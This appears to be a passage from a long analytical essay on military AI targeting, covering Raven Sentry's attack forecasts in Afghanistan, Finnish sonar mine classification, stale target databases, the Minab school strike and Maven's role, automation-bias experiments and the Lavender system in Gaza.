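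The team used only unclassified data: optical and radar images from commercial satellites, press reports, social media posts and map data. It briefly tried a classified database that analysts in Afghanistan relied on, but moving the contents to an unclassified network was too slow. Because the team's data was open, a commercial partner's engineers, who had no security clearances, could work with it, and the team could share its findings with Afghan forces.

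To build training examples, analysts started with press reports of past attacks. They then searched images and posts from the surrounding area over the previous several weeks for activity that came before each attack, such as movement along infiltration routes or unusual activity at a known meeting place. Afghan partners pointed out signs that the Americans would have missed. Much of the work was typing entries into spreadsheets by hand, using standard codes for provinces and a grid of one-kilometre squares for locations. The team also gave the model data on background conditions. Attacks were more likely when it was warmer than 40 degrees Fahrenheit (about 4°C), less than 30 per cent of the moon was lit, and it was not raining.

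Starting from press reports was practical because an attack big enough to make the news was probably big enough for a satellite to detect the preparations. But the model therefore learned from attacks that journalists had heard about, so it may have performed worse in districts where few journalists worked.

The prototype learned from three databases of past attacks and then monitored 17 commercial sources of geographical data, among other feeds. A warning usually required several anomalies together. Analysts turned the results into weekly reports, which named a government centre, a period of higher risk and the grid square with the unusual activity. One sample report warned of an attack on the provincial centre in Jalalabad between 1 and 12 July. A report might also predict the number of deaths, for example 41, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 55.

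In October 2020 the analysts judged that Raven Sentry was about 70 per cent accurate, and it began to run full-time. In tests it had warned of more than 41 attacks in five provinces with a history of violence, usually over 48 hours ahead. Spahr doesn't define the 70 per cent figure or report how many warnings were false. The developers accepted some false alarms so that they would miss fewer attacks, as doctors do in cancer screening.

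The number should also be compared with guesswork. If insurgents attacked a town at random an average of three times a month, a warning that covered any 12 days would come true about 70 per cent of the time without any intelligence. They presumably attacked most centres far less often, in which case Raven Sentry did better than guesswork, but the published account doesn't include enough information to calculate by how much.

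The analysts treated a warning as a raw report and used it to decide where to look. Before relying on it, they compared it with classified imagery and intercepted signals, which added new information because the model had never used those sources. The warnings then helped operators decide where to send surveillance and strike aircraft. The team also taught new analysts about the system's weaknesses so that they would not trust it blindly.

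The end of the war in August 2021 stopped the trial after about ten months of full-time operation. That was too short a time to learn whether the Taliban would have changed their habits had they known about the system. Spahr expects adversaries to find simple countermeasures, as Iraqi insurgents did when they burned tyres in the street to obscure the view of American aircraft. He also stresses that people had to maintain the system constantly, because sources changed and new report formats kept appearing.

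Raven Sentry doesn't really refute CSET's doubts about predicting uprisings. It predicted one kind of attack, in a war that had already produced 18 years of open-source data. Some attacks happened in the same places and seasons, and with the same weapons, as attacks on Soviet forces in the 1980s. There is no comparable data for predicting a first uprising in a peaceful country.

### Poor sensor data in the Baltic

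A better algorithm can partly make up for bad data. *War Machine Learning* (Vasankari, 2026), a University of Turku dissertation by a former naval officer, tests how far. The Finnish Navy supplied 1,299 images from a side-scan sonar, which maps the seabed with sound. Each showed a mine, a mine-like object, a rock or a wreck. Vasankari and his co-authors tried older statistical methods and modern neural networks, then combined the best models, giving each more weight on the images it handled best.

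The combination beat each model used alone. Its best accuracy was 73.29 per cent, on an easier version of the task that merged mines with mine-like objects. Vasankari concluded that the models were not reliable enough for operational use, and he blames the data. There were too few images, and the post-processing system they came from had reduced their resolution, possibly removing useful detail. The recorded positions of the objects were also imprecise, so the team could not properly test whether the software found them in the right place.

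The explanation is plausible, especially as studies with cleaner or artificial sonar data report higher accuracy. *Mine-JEPA* (2026), another study of mine recognition in sonar images, notes that earlier methods using hand-designed features also often performed poorly when data was scarce. But the Finnish team didn't repeat the test with full-resolution images from the same sonar, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from having too few images and how much from their poor quality. The distinction matters because a navy can collect more images with the equipment it has, but keeping the original resolution means changing how its systems store data.

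Vasankari suspects the problem is widespread. Sonar operators examine contacts every day and know a great deal about them, but developers have to start from nothing unless the systems save the operators' judgements with the images.

### Remedies and what they cost

Someone must be responsible for correcting wrong records. Hultz explains in *The Biggest Mistake the Pentagon Made in Early AI Adoption* that Pentagon programme offices could buy AI tools but had little power over old databases that belonged to other commands, services and companies. In 2021 and 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the department lacked complete, accurate and standardised data on logistics, maintenance and readiness. This evidence is more about spare parts than targets, but a target file with several contributors can have the same defect. Naming an owner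 for each database is easy, but the owner also needs staff and the authority to overrule commands that would rather keep their own versions.

Expiry dates limit the number of stale records by removing an entry from the list of approved targets unless someone has checked it within a fixed period. Suppose 2 per cent of the buildings on a list change use each year, and analysts check every entry once a year, spread evenly over the year. The average entry was last checked six months ago, so about 1 per cent of entries are stale, or 10 in a list of 1,000. Quarterly checks reduce that to 2 or 3 but take four times the work. At two hours a check, quarterly reviews of 1,000 buildings take 8,000 hours a year, or four to five full-time analysts, and a list of 20,000 would need nearly a hundred. A headquarters could save effort by checking buildings near homes and schools more often than isolated radar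 sites. It would also need a rule for the first day of a war, when a commander may want to strike a target whose record expired the week before.

Software might do part of this checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want military data automatically compared with public services such as Google Maps, with anomalies flagged for a person to review. This would take far less work than having an analyst check every file, and it would use information from outside the military's ageing databases. But public maps also contain errors, and a missing label is not evidence that a building is empty of civilians.

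Provenance records state where an item came from, when, and who has changed it since. If a source turns out to be unreliable or an enemy has tampered with it, analysts can use the records to find everything that depended on it. Whitty wants armed forces to keep similar records for models, as they do for a pilot's qualifications, and to compare a retrained model's performance with its earlier results. A drop might mean somebody has corrupted the data. Filling in these records takes time, and intelligence agencies have a reason to leave them incomplete, because an entry about a report's origin can expose an informant.

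Shared formats allow corrections made in one system to be used in others. Raven Sentry's standard province codes are a small example. Vasankari proposes that armed forces buy equipment under contracts that require open interfaces and a way to save operators' judgements. New equipment can meet these requirements fairly easily, but old systems need translation software or replacement. Shared formats also don't remove secrecy restrictions. For allies who cannot exchange classified images, Vasankari suggests federated learning, in which each country trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. He says this still needs testing in realistic multinational exercises.

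Field feedback like that from Maven's button requires analysts' time, bandwidth and a team of labellers on call. It also requires more testing, because each retrained model is in effect a new one and earlier test results may no longer apply. Whitty doubts that there will always be time for this in battle. Even forces with a constant supply of combat video may not use it. Vasankari spent ten days in the Kyiv region in July 2025 and found that drone pilots' stations could record video, but he heard that nobody was using the recordings in a coordinated way. He calls his analysis largely speculative because companies were reluctant to discuss the subject.

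The Pentagon's 2023 Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy adopted much of this thinking. Under the strategy, according to Hultz, effective AI requires data that is visible to those who need it, trustworthy, and able to move between systems. The strategy also lists "[f]ast, precise, and resilient kill chains" among its intended outcomes, as Spahr notes, so it calls for speed as well as slow work on data. Hultz describes the gains since then as modest but measurable, but his examples, predictive maintenance and logistics tools, don't show whether target records have improved.

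### Fielding a system before its data is clean

Many developers and officers would object that an armed force that waits for clean data will never field anything. Maven's history supports them. Its team fielded flawed software and improved it within days, which it could not have done with archived video alone. Raven Sentry's team never finished cleaning its data either.

Delay can also lead to deaths. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven played no part in the strike, and Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who claimed that the victims would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed AI for drone cameras. Nobody can test this claim, and the software of the time was often wrong. But staffs without AI also work from bad data, so it is fairer to compare AI's error rate with theirs than with perfection.

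The objection is strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Allen reports that AI experts had advised the Pentagon to begin with a narrow problem in which no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be disastrous. Counting cars in drone video was such a problem. When the software mistook a palm tree for a person, an analyst could correct it with a click, and the correction improved the next version. Whitty reasons similarly about how much freedom to give a system, arguing that the worse the consequences of an error, the more a person must be involved before anything happens.

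When an army acts on a list of fixed targets, a stale entry looks normal on the screen, so users see nothing to correct and may learn of the error only after a bomb has hit a clinic. It is reasonable for an army to use software to sort, search and compare such records while many of them are still wrong, and doing so may help it find the errors faster. But before it strikes a particular building, it needs a recent check of that building, which takes far less time than cleaning the whole database.

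## What went wrong in the strike on the school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The building had once been part of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The US targeting database still listed it as a military site about ten years after a wall had separated it from the base.

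The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Satellite images, videos and missile fragments show where the school stood, how the site changed and what kind of missile struck it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command (Centcom), came close to accepting responsibility in May, when he said preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, Zee News reports. But almost everything known about decisions inside the American headquarters comes from officials who spoke anonymously. They agree that the record was out of date but disagree about why nobody caught it.

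### How the school stayed on the target list

The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence went up between the school building and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. Watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and blue and pink walls appeared. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) dates the wall separating the school from the base to 2015 and notes a play area on Google Earth from 2017. Reuters found that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, as Albergotti recalls in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

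In 2019 a US analyst wrote a note about the site, but in a tool that had no link to the official target database. An official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. The Free Press Journal, summarising a Bloomberg investigation from September, describes the note only as observations about modifications to the site. If the note mentioned only modifications, anyone who read it would have had a reason to look again but would not have known that the building was a school.

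The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The Decoder reports that its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule and that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that for the Minab site this was probably either Centcom's intelligence staff or the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Neither had much reason to revisit the entry. Iran's navy had long been a low priority for the DIA, and a former defence official said that a target, once listed, may not be reviewed again until someone considers striking it, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*.

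Linking the two systems would probably have stopped the strike if the note did call the building a school. Reviewing each entry by a fixed date could have prevented it even without the note, because anyone who examined a new image after 2017 could have seen the playground.

Targeting officials reportedly used pictures that were about seven years old and did not show the school, but commercial images from 2018 already showed a football field and brightly painted structures. Either the pictures were older than reported, or they showed the building and nobody recognised it as a school. A newer image would have solved the problem only in the first case. Albergotti's sources make the second case easy to believe, because a reviewer who doesn't compare a picture with an earlier one has little reason to doubt the label.

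Early accounts also conflicted about what the planners thought the building was. One of The Washington Post's sources said the building was on the target list as a factory. Another said there was an arms depot nearby and didn't know whether the missile had gone to the wrong place or the planners had mistaken the school for the depot. Later reports all say an outdated entry listed the building as an IRGC facility, which fits the site's history better.

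### The checks that remained

Several people should have looked at the target again before the war, and they could have caught the wrong entry in the database. They had little time. The Trump administration ordered an overwhelming opening assault, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports the White House's count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the first day's total.

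Reviewers normally recheck targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti's sources. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, according to The New York Times. Rechecking 1,000 targets at two hours each would take 2,000 hours, or about 84 analysts working twelve-hour shifts for two days. The two agencies have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the military's combatant commands. A full recheck would therefore have been a strain but not obviously impossible, and the United States could have started it earlier because it chose the day of the attack. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets in a war launched by choice is different from responding to an attack.

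Commanders may even have received a system warning that a recheck was necessary. In CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency". The warnings appeared in the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

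If this is right, a warning was too weak a safeguard. A rule that each entry expires unless it is renewed with a recent image would have protected the school, provided that commanders could not waive the rule on the first day of a war. The reports don't mention how many targets carried the warning. If most did, the warnings gave commanders no particular reason to worry about Minab, but did give them a good reason to delay strikes on the whole list or shorten it.

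US doctrine also offered an optional procedure, target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Centcom used the procedure.

Staff who specialise in preventing civilian harm could have provided another check. Their teams help draw up no-strike lists, confirm that targets are military, identify areas where many civilians live and suggest smaller weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. The rules didn't require one of these specialists to review the Minab site, and officials told Bloomberg that none did.

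It is unclear whether the full team would have found the school. One person reviewing 1,000 targets in 48 hours without sleep would have had less than three minutes for each, and ten people sharing the work would have had about 29. Twenty-nine minutes might be enough to notice a football field, but only with a recent image. The team's slower work on no-strike lists might have helped more. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating those lists. He also said people already knew the list was out of date while he worked there. The cuts didn't create the mistake, but they removed people who might have corrected it.

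### The morning of 28 February

Saturday is a school day in Iran. When teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., they called parents and asked them to collect their children. State media announced at 10:15 that schools across the country would close. Many children were still in the building when the missiles hit.

The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45. But Abdollah Karyanipak, who lost two sons, told The Washington Post that he reached the school at about 11:20 and was waiting outside when the first explosion knocked him over. He heard two more blasts five or ten seconds later.

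Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school, while Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* claims at least three. AP could not verify the number but found that munitions had struck at least five buildings in the compound. The type of missile is more certain. Weapons experts recognised a Tomahawk in a video and in fragments, and the United States is the only country fighting in the war that has Tomahawks.

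More accurate guidance could not have helped by this stage, because a Tomahawk flies to the coordinates that people give it, and Centcom officers had created these from the outdated data. The error was also deadlier because the strike happened during school hours. The building would have been empty at night, but planners who believed it was a military facility had no reason to think about when children would be inside.

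Published death tolls differ, partly because Iran shut down the internet and kept most foreign reporters out. Airwars, a London group that investigates civilian deaths, spent months matching names to public records. The prosecutor in Minab gave a separate breakdown in April, which *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports in full. The prosecutor's list includes 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from the clinic next door and a pregnant teacher's unborn child.

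| Who gives the figure | Dead | Children among them | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | At least 175 | "Many" | The Washington Post |
| Iranian state media | 168 | No breakdown | AP |
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 | Cohen |
| Prosecutor in Minab | 156 | 120 pupils | DeCamp |
| Airwars | 157 named, 168 at most | 123 | AP |

The Airwars figure is the best supported because it is based on identified people, and the prosecutor's figure is very close to it. The figure of 168 dead children is probably the total number of deaths, misreported as the number of children.

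### What Maven and Claude did in the campaign

Five people told The Washington Post that US and Israeli forces were both using Palantir's Maven software in the war. Israel denies any part in the Minab strike. For US forces, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates, ranked them by importance and helped assess the damage after strikes. Klare reports that it also proposed which unit should strike, from what direction and with which munition. People familiar with the Pentagon's review said that Maven did in minutes much of the work of preparing target lists that had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts.

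The Minab school went through this process with its old label, in a record that people had written and failed to correct. According to the officials behind Bloomberg's account, Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day.

Claude, a large language model made by the company Anthropic, had been part of the system since late 2024, and accounts of its role conflict:

- The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.
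- Klare describes Maven and Claude together as able to generate target lists by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and to rank them.
- The New York Times reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.
- Albergotti gives it the smallest part, scanning and summarising documents.

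Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If an officer asks for every missile battery near the coast, in order of importance, and the software assembles the list from existing records, one reporter could say that it suggested the targets and another that it only processed information about them. The figure of 1,000 is also the number of targets that US forces struck that day, so The Decoder may have credited Claude with the output of the whole system. Anthropic declined to comment to The Washington Post.

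None of these accounts shows that Claude handled the Minab file. If it did summarise a file that described the building as a naval facility, even a faithful summary would have repeated the mistake.

### Software, analysts or commanders?

Albergotti's sources, who were former military officials and people who knew aspects of the campaign, blamed the humans who build target lists. They are very probably right about where the error began, because the site's military label was older than Maven, which started in 2017. Officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and the newspaper compared the case with the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time of the embassy bombing, told Congress afterwards that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

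But an old error on a list doesn't explain why nobody caught the mistake before the strike. Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, since a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is a good reason to build software that makes those checks, but it doesn't justify the software Centcom was using, which processed the target without anyone discovering the problem.

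Six months later, Bloomberg reported that the software had played a larger role, citing more than two dozen current and former officials, some of whom had taken part in the Pentagon's inquiry. They said some Centcom personnel had relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence. This would be automation bias, which researchers have also observed in experiments.

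Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or any faults in the intelligence, and that nothing indicated that its software had caused the strike. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government was responsible for the data, but added that users can come to expect more from a system than its contract promises. For example, an analyst who sees a clean file may well assume that it has been checked.

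After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the matter said the functions had already found some anomalies. Their addition suggests that Maven had not made these checks before, and that staff who relied on it for them were mistaken. Nobody has published a test of whether the new functions would have flagged the school. They would have needed the 2019 note, a recent image or some other outside source, because the targeting record itself contained no contradiction.

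CNN's account puts more of the blame on senior commanders and is in some tension with Bloomberg's. Bloomberg reports that staff trusted the software to warn them, while CNN reports that it did issue warnings and commanders carried on. Both could be true if the alerts concerned only the age of the records, while the staff expected Maven to compare their contents with other evidence, or if the alerts reached different people. But if everyone working on the target saw a message that the data needed rechecking, it is much harder to blame misplaced trust in the software. The Pentagon's investigators have the computer logs that could settle this.

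The outdated record is the best-supported cause, because all three accounts include it and satellite images independently show that the label was wrong. The explanations for why nobody corrected it have less support. CNN's relies on three anonymous sources, and Bloomberg's relies on more people but reaches the public second-hand. The two explanations also call for different remedies. If staff trusted Maven too much, they need better training and a screen that shows what the software has not checked. If commanders bypassed its warnings, neither change would help much, and a limit they could not waive would have been more useful.

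AI probably contributed indirectly, by helping a headquarters prepare a very long target list quickly and giving some of its staff false confidence in the result. The same record could have led to the same strike without Maven, just as an old map led to the strike in Belgrade. A slower staff might have struck fewer targets on the first day, but those might still have included the school.

### The unpublished report and the UN's finding

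The US military knew much of this early. Within a week, it had completed the first two stages of its damage assessment, which indicated that the United States had hit the school. A third stage, in which DIA analysts would normally examine all the relevant imagery and intelligence, had not begun by early July, according to Cohen's sources. One US official defended this, saying that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. But the sources said that Centcom had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews. If so, commanders who were still striking Iran could not use the interviews to avoid a similar mistake.

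A general from outside Centcom submitted an initial report in April, and Centcom has held it since. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that in mid-October Hegseth's advisers were telling Pentagon staff it would not be published until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Officials said the work had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon's official answer was that it was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site relaying an article in The Atlantic, wrote that the causes had still not been given. By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul drone strike of August 2021 and described its operations in less than a month.

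Congress may force publication. A draft defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to send the House Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft has a similar aim. But the 30 days in the House version would not begin as long as the Pentagon says the investigation is unfinished.

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he acknowledged that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was possible, but doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

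In September, a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike the same day that killed 22 people in Lamerd, Hindustan Times reports. The mission said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Its report isn't binding. White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict.

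The mission's wording addresses the legal distinction between a violation and a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be military. Breaking this rule is a violation even if nobody meant to hit a school. A war crime also requires that an individual acted deliberately or recklessly. Some pupils' fathers served with the IRGC on the base, but children are civilians whatever their parents do.

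The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify can itself be evidence of recklessness. CNN's claim about the warnings therefore matters for the law as well as for software design. A commander who read a warning that a record was old and approved the strike to save time knowingly took the risk, while one who never learned the record was old may have been careless.

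## Does a person who approves AI output really decide?

US forces struck the school in Minab during a campaign whose commander wrote that people would always make the final targeting decisions. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

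Someone who approves a target makes a real decision only if they could have refused it for a good reason. To do so, they need time to examine the target, some information that the software didn't already use, and enough authority to say no. Without these, their approval doesn't show that anyone judged the target.

### How approval becomes a formality

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, explain that a human in the loop may have no real control if they don't understand the system, can't follow all its steps, or are too slow to step in. The paper also describes a case in which review works. Security software flags someone as a threat, a guard checks the video and sees that the person is unarmed, and nothing further happens. The guard could correct the software because he had the footage and time to watch it. If his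 screen had shown only a name and a score, he could have done little except agree or guess.

Incentives can also make approval a formality. Suppose a headquarters counts the targets each officer approves in a shift. An officer who refuses a target has to explain the refusal in writing and perhaps defend it to a commander who wants the target struck. Approving it requires no explanation, and if the target turns out to be wrong, the officer shares the blame with the analysts and the software company. He may therefore approve too many targets even if he doesn't particularly trust the software.

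Automation bias is a different problem, because the person could refuse but trusts the machine too much to do so. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, when someone acts on a wrong cue, from errors of omission, when someone fails to act because no alert came. Omissions are harder to notice afterwards, since there may be no record that anyone considered the question.

Better software can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong and an officer reviews 30 an hour, he meets an error about once every three hours and twenty minutes. After a week of finding few errors, he has good reason to expect the next recommendation to be correct, and he may stop looking closely.

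### The time budget

If *r* people share *n* targets an hour, and one person checks each target, then

seconds per target = 3,600 × *r* / *n*.

On the Maven figures, a person has 120 seconds per target at 30 targets an hour and 45 seconds at 80. When 20 people share 1,000 decisions an hour, each person has 72 seconds per decision. If two people must examine every target separately, that falls to 36 seconds per check.

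Suppose a basic check of a building means opening the file (10 seconds), examining a recent image (40 seconds), comparing it with an older one (30 seconds) and looking at what stands nearby (20 seconds). These steps take 100 seconds, so an officer can complete them at 30 targets an hour but not at 80. Calling another unit to ask who has been using the building takes several minutes, which is too long at either rate. Reviewing each target for ten minutes would require 14 reviewers at 80 targets an hour and 167 at 1,000.

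These figures cover only the final approval. If two analysts have already studied a target for an hour, 45 seconds may be enough for an officer to confirm that the file is complete. But if the software assembled the file and nobody else has opened it, those 45 seconds are the only human review.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a late human override is the least reliable way to fix an algorithm's errors, because time is short and information is incomplete. If so, a headquarters would gain more from adding an analyst at the start of the targeting cycle, who can still send a drone for another look, than from requiring a second approval at the end.

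### What experiments show about trust in AI advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to AI advice in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Britain, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only city dwellers. Respondents decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

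People with the least experience with AI were slightly inclined to *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is the better guide. Those with a little more experience relied on AI too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the overconfidence of beginners in other subjects. A short introductory course on AI could therefore make soldiers too trusting. However, there were few real experts at the top of the scale, as only 25 of the 9,000 respondents correctly answered the survey's questions about how AI works.

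Horowitz and Kahn saw no reason to think that soldiers would do this task differently from the public. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin tested this in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university.

Each respondent classified ten aircraft by wing and tail shape, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. The advice was right or wrong at random. The survey described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. The researchers measured errors only on the five easier pictures, because the harder ones could hide a feature that respondents needed to check the advice.

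| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of the trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Changed their answer when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
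| Changed their answer when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Cadets also took into account how well tested the adviser was said to be, while the public responded almost the same either way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made no significant difference to either group.

The public may have had a good reason to accept advice. They got 52 per cent right when practising, and guessing would have given them about 50. Someone who can't identify an aircraft can sensibly follow an adviser. The cadets were better at the task, but the difference between the groups remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, so skill probably doesn't explain all of it. They suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making helped, but acknowledge that their study can't prove this. The cadets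 were volunteers, and they took the survey three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the respondent's first answer. But 702 people saw 3,510 easier pictures, about 45 per cent of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 trials with advice. The published analysis includes 1,592, so it seems to cover all of these trials, even those in which the AI agreed with the respondent. People who gave the right answer, received matching advice and kept their answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. If this happened, the aversion figure of 45 per cent is much too high. The result for automation bias is more reliable, because it counts only respondents who switched to a wrong answer.

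Algorithm aversion can be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

Better evidence of aversion comes from Israel. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, but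 warns that this is one study with clear limitations (*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026).

The study is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to AI, but it doesn't show that they review targets well. An officer who approves nearly everything, whether it comes from a colleague or a computer, will show no special deference to the computer when the two are compared. According to a reader's summary of the paper, posted under *AI for Military Support* (2026) on Schneier on Security, vengefulness towards the enemy was among the other factors that increased approval.

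Senior American officers also have reservations about AI. In October 2023 Lushenko (2026), as he reports in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, most of them aged between 36 and 55. He used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of a product at once to find out how much each one matters. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. The descriptions varied nine features, such as precision, autonomy and civilian casualties. On a scale from 0 to 1:

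- The highest level of civilian casualties lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest level, which was 0–2 casualties.
- Full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that kept some human control.
- The highest precision raised it by 0.11 compared with moderate precision.
- International regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with no regulation.

Manual operation also reduced trust compared with mixed control, so the officers wanted some automation. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But a stated attitude is weak evidence of behaviour. An officer can distrust AI in a survey and still approve its recommendations when tired and facing a long queue of files. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the stress and lack of sleep of a crisis.

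The cadet study has a similar limit, because ten pictures in about 12 minutes are very different from weeks of reviewing targets. It also couldn't measure errors of omission, because respondents could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims that approval became a formality in war concern Lavender, a system the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used in Gaza to rate people as suspected militants. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported them in early April 2024 for +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its partner Local Call. He interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting systems.

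According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender reportedly used data on patterns of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. It scored each person on these data and flagged the highest scorers for possible attack. Responsible Statecraft reports that the scores ran from 1 to 100, and that another program, Where's Daddy, alerted soldiers when a suspected militant returned home.

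All these data are indirect. People in a war may change address because their homes have been bombed, and a militant's cousin or doctor may call him as often as another militant does. An officer who checks only whether the score matches the data will not discover that someone has been mistaken for a militant. He also needs to know who else is in the house, which a person's score does not measure.

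CIGI's *AI at War* summarises the investigation's claims that Lavender identified about 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the early weeks of the war, and that officers often approved a target in under 20 seconds although the system had a reported error rate of 10 per cent. According to Outside the Beltway's *Israel Used AI Machine ‘Lavender’ To Target Hamas*, one officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and felt he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

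If the 10 per cent error rate applies to everyone on the list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, approval would take nearly 6,200 hours, which 50 analysts on twelve-hour shifts could complete in less than eleven days. A longer review therefore depended on staff and priorities as much as on technology, although the IDF might have had trouble finding 50 suitable analysts in the first weeks of the war.

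Israel disputes that a machine chose whom to kill, saying that a person must always approve any lethal or destructive action. Wood and colleagues report this claim in their account of Gospel, a companion system to Lavender that proposes buildings and infrastructure as targets, which Israel has likened to a glorified Excel sheet. According to the NZ Herald, an intelligence analyst vetted each building, tunnel or rocket that Israeli algorithms proposed as a target, and a senior officer then added it to the target bank. It is unclear whether people flagged by Lavender went through the same checks.

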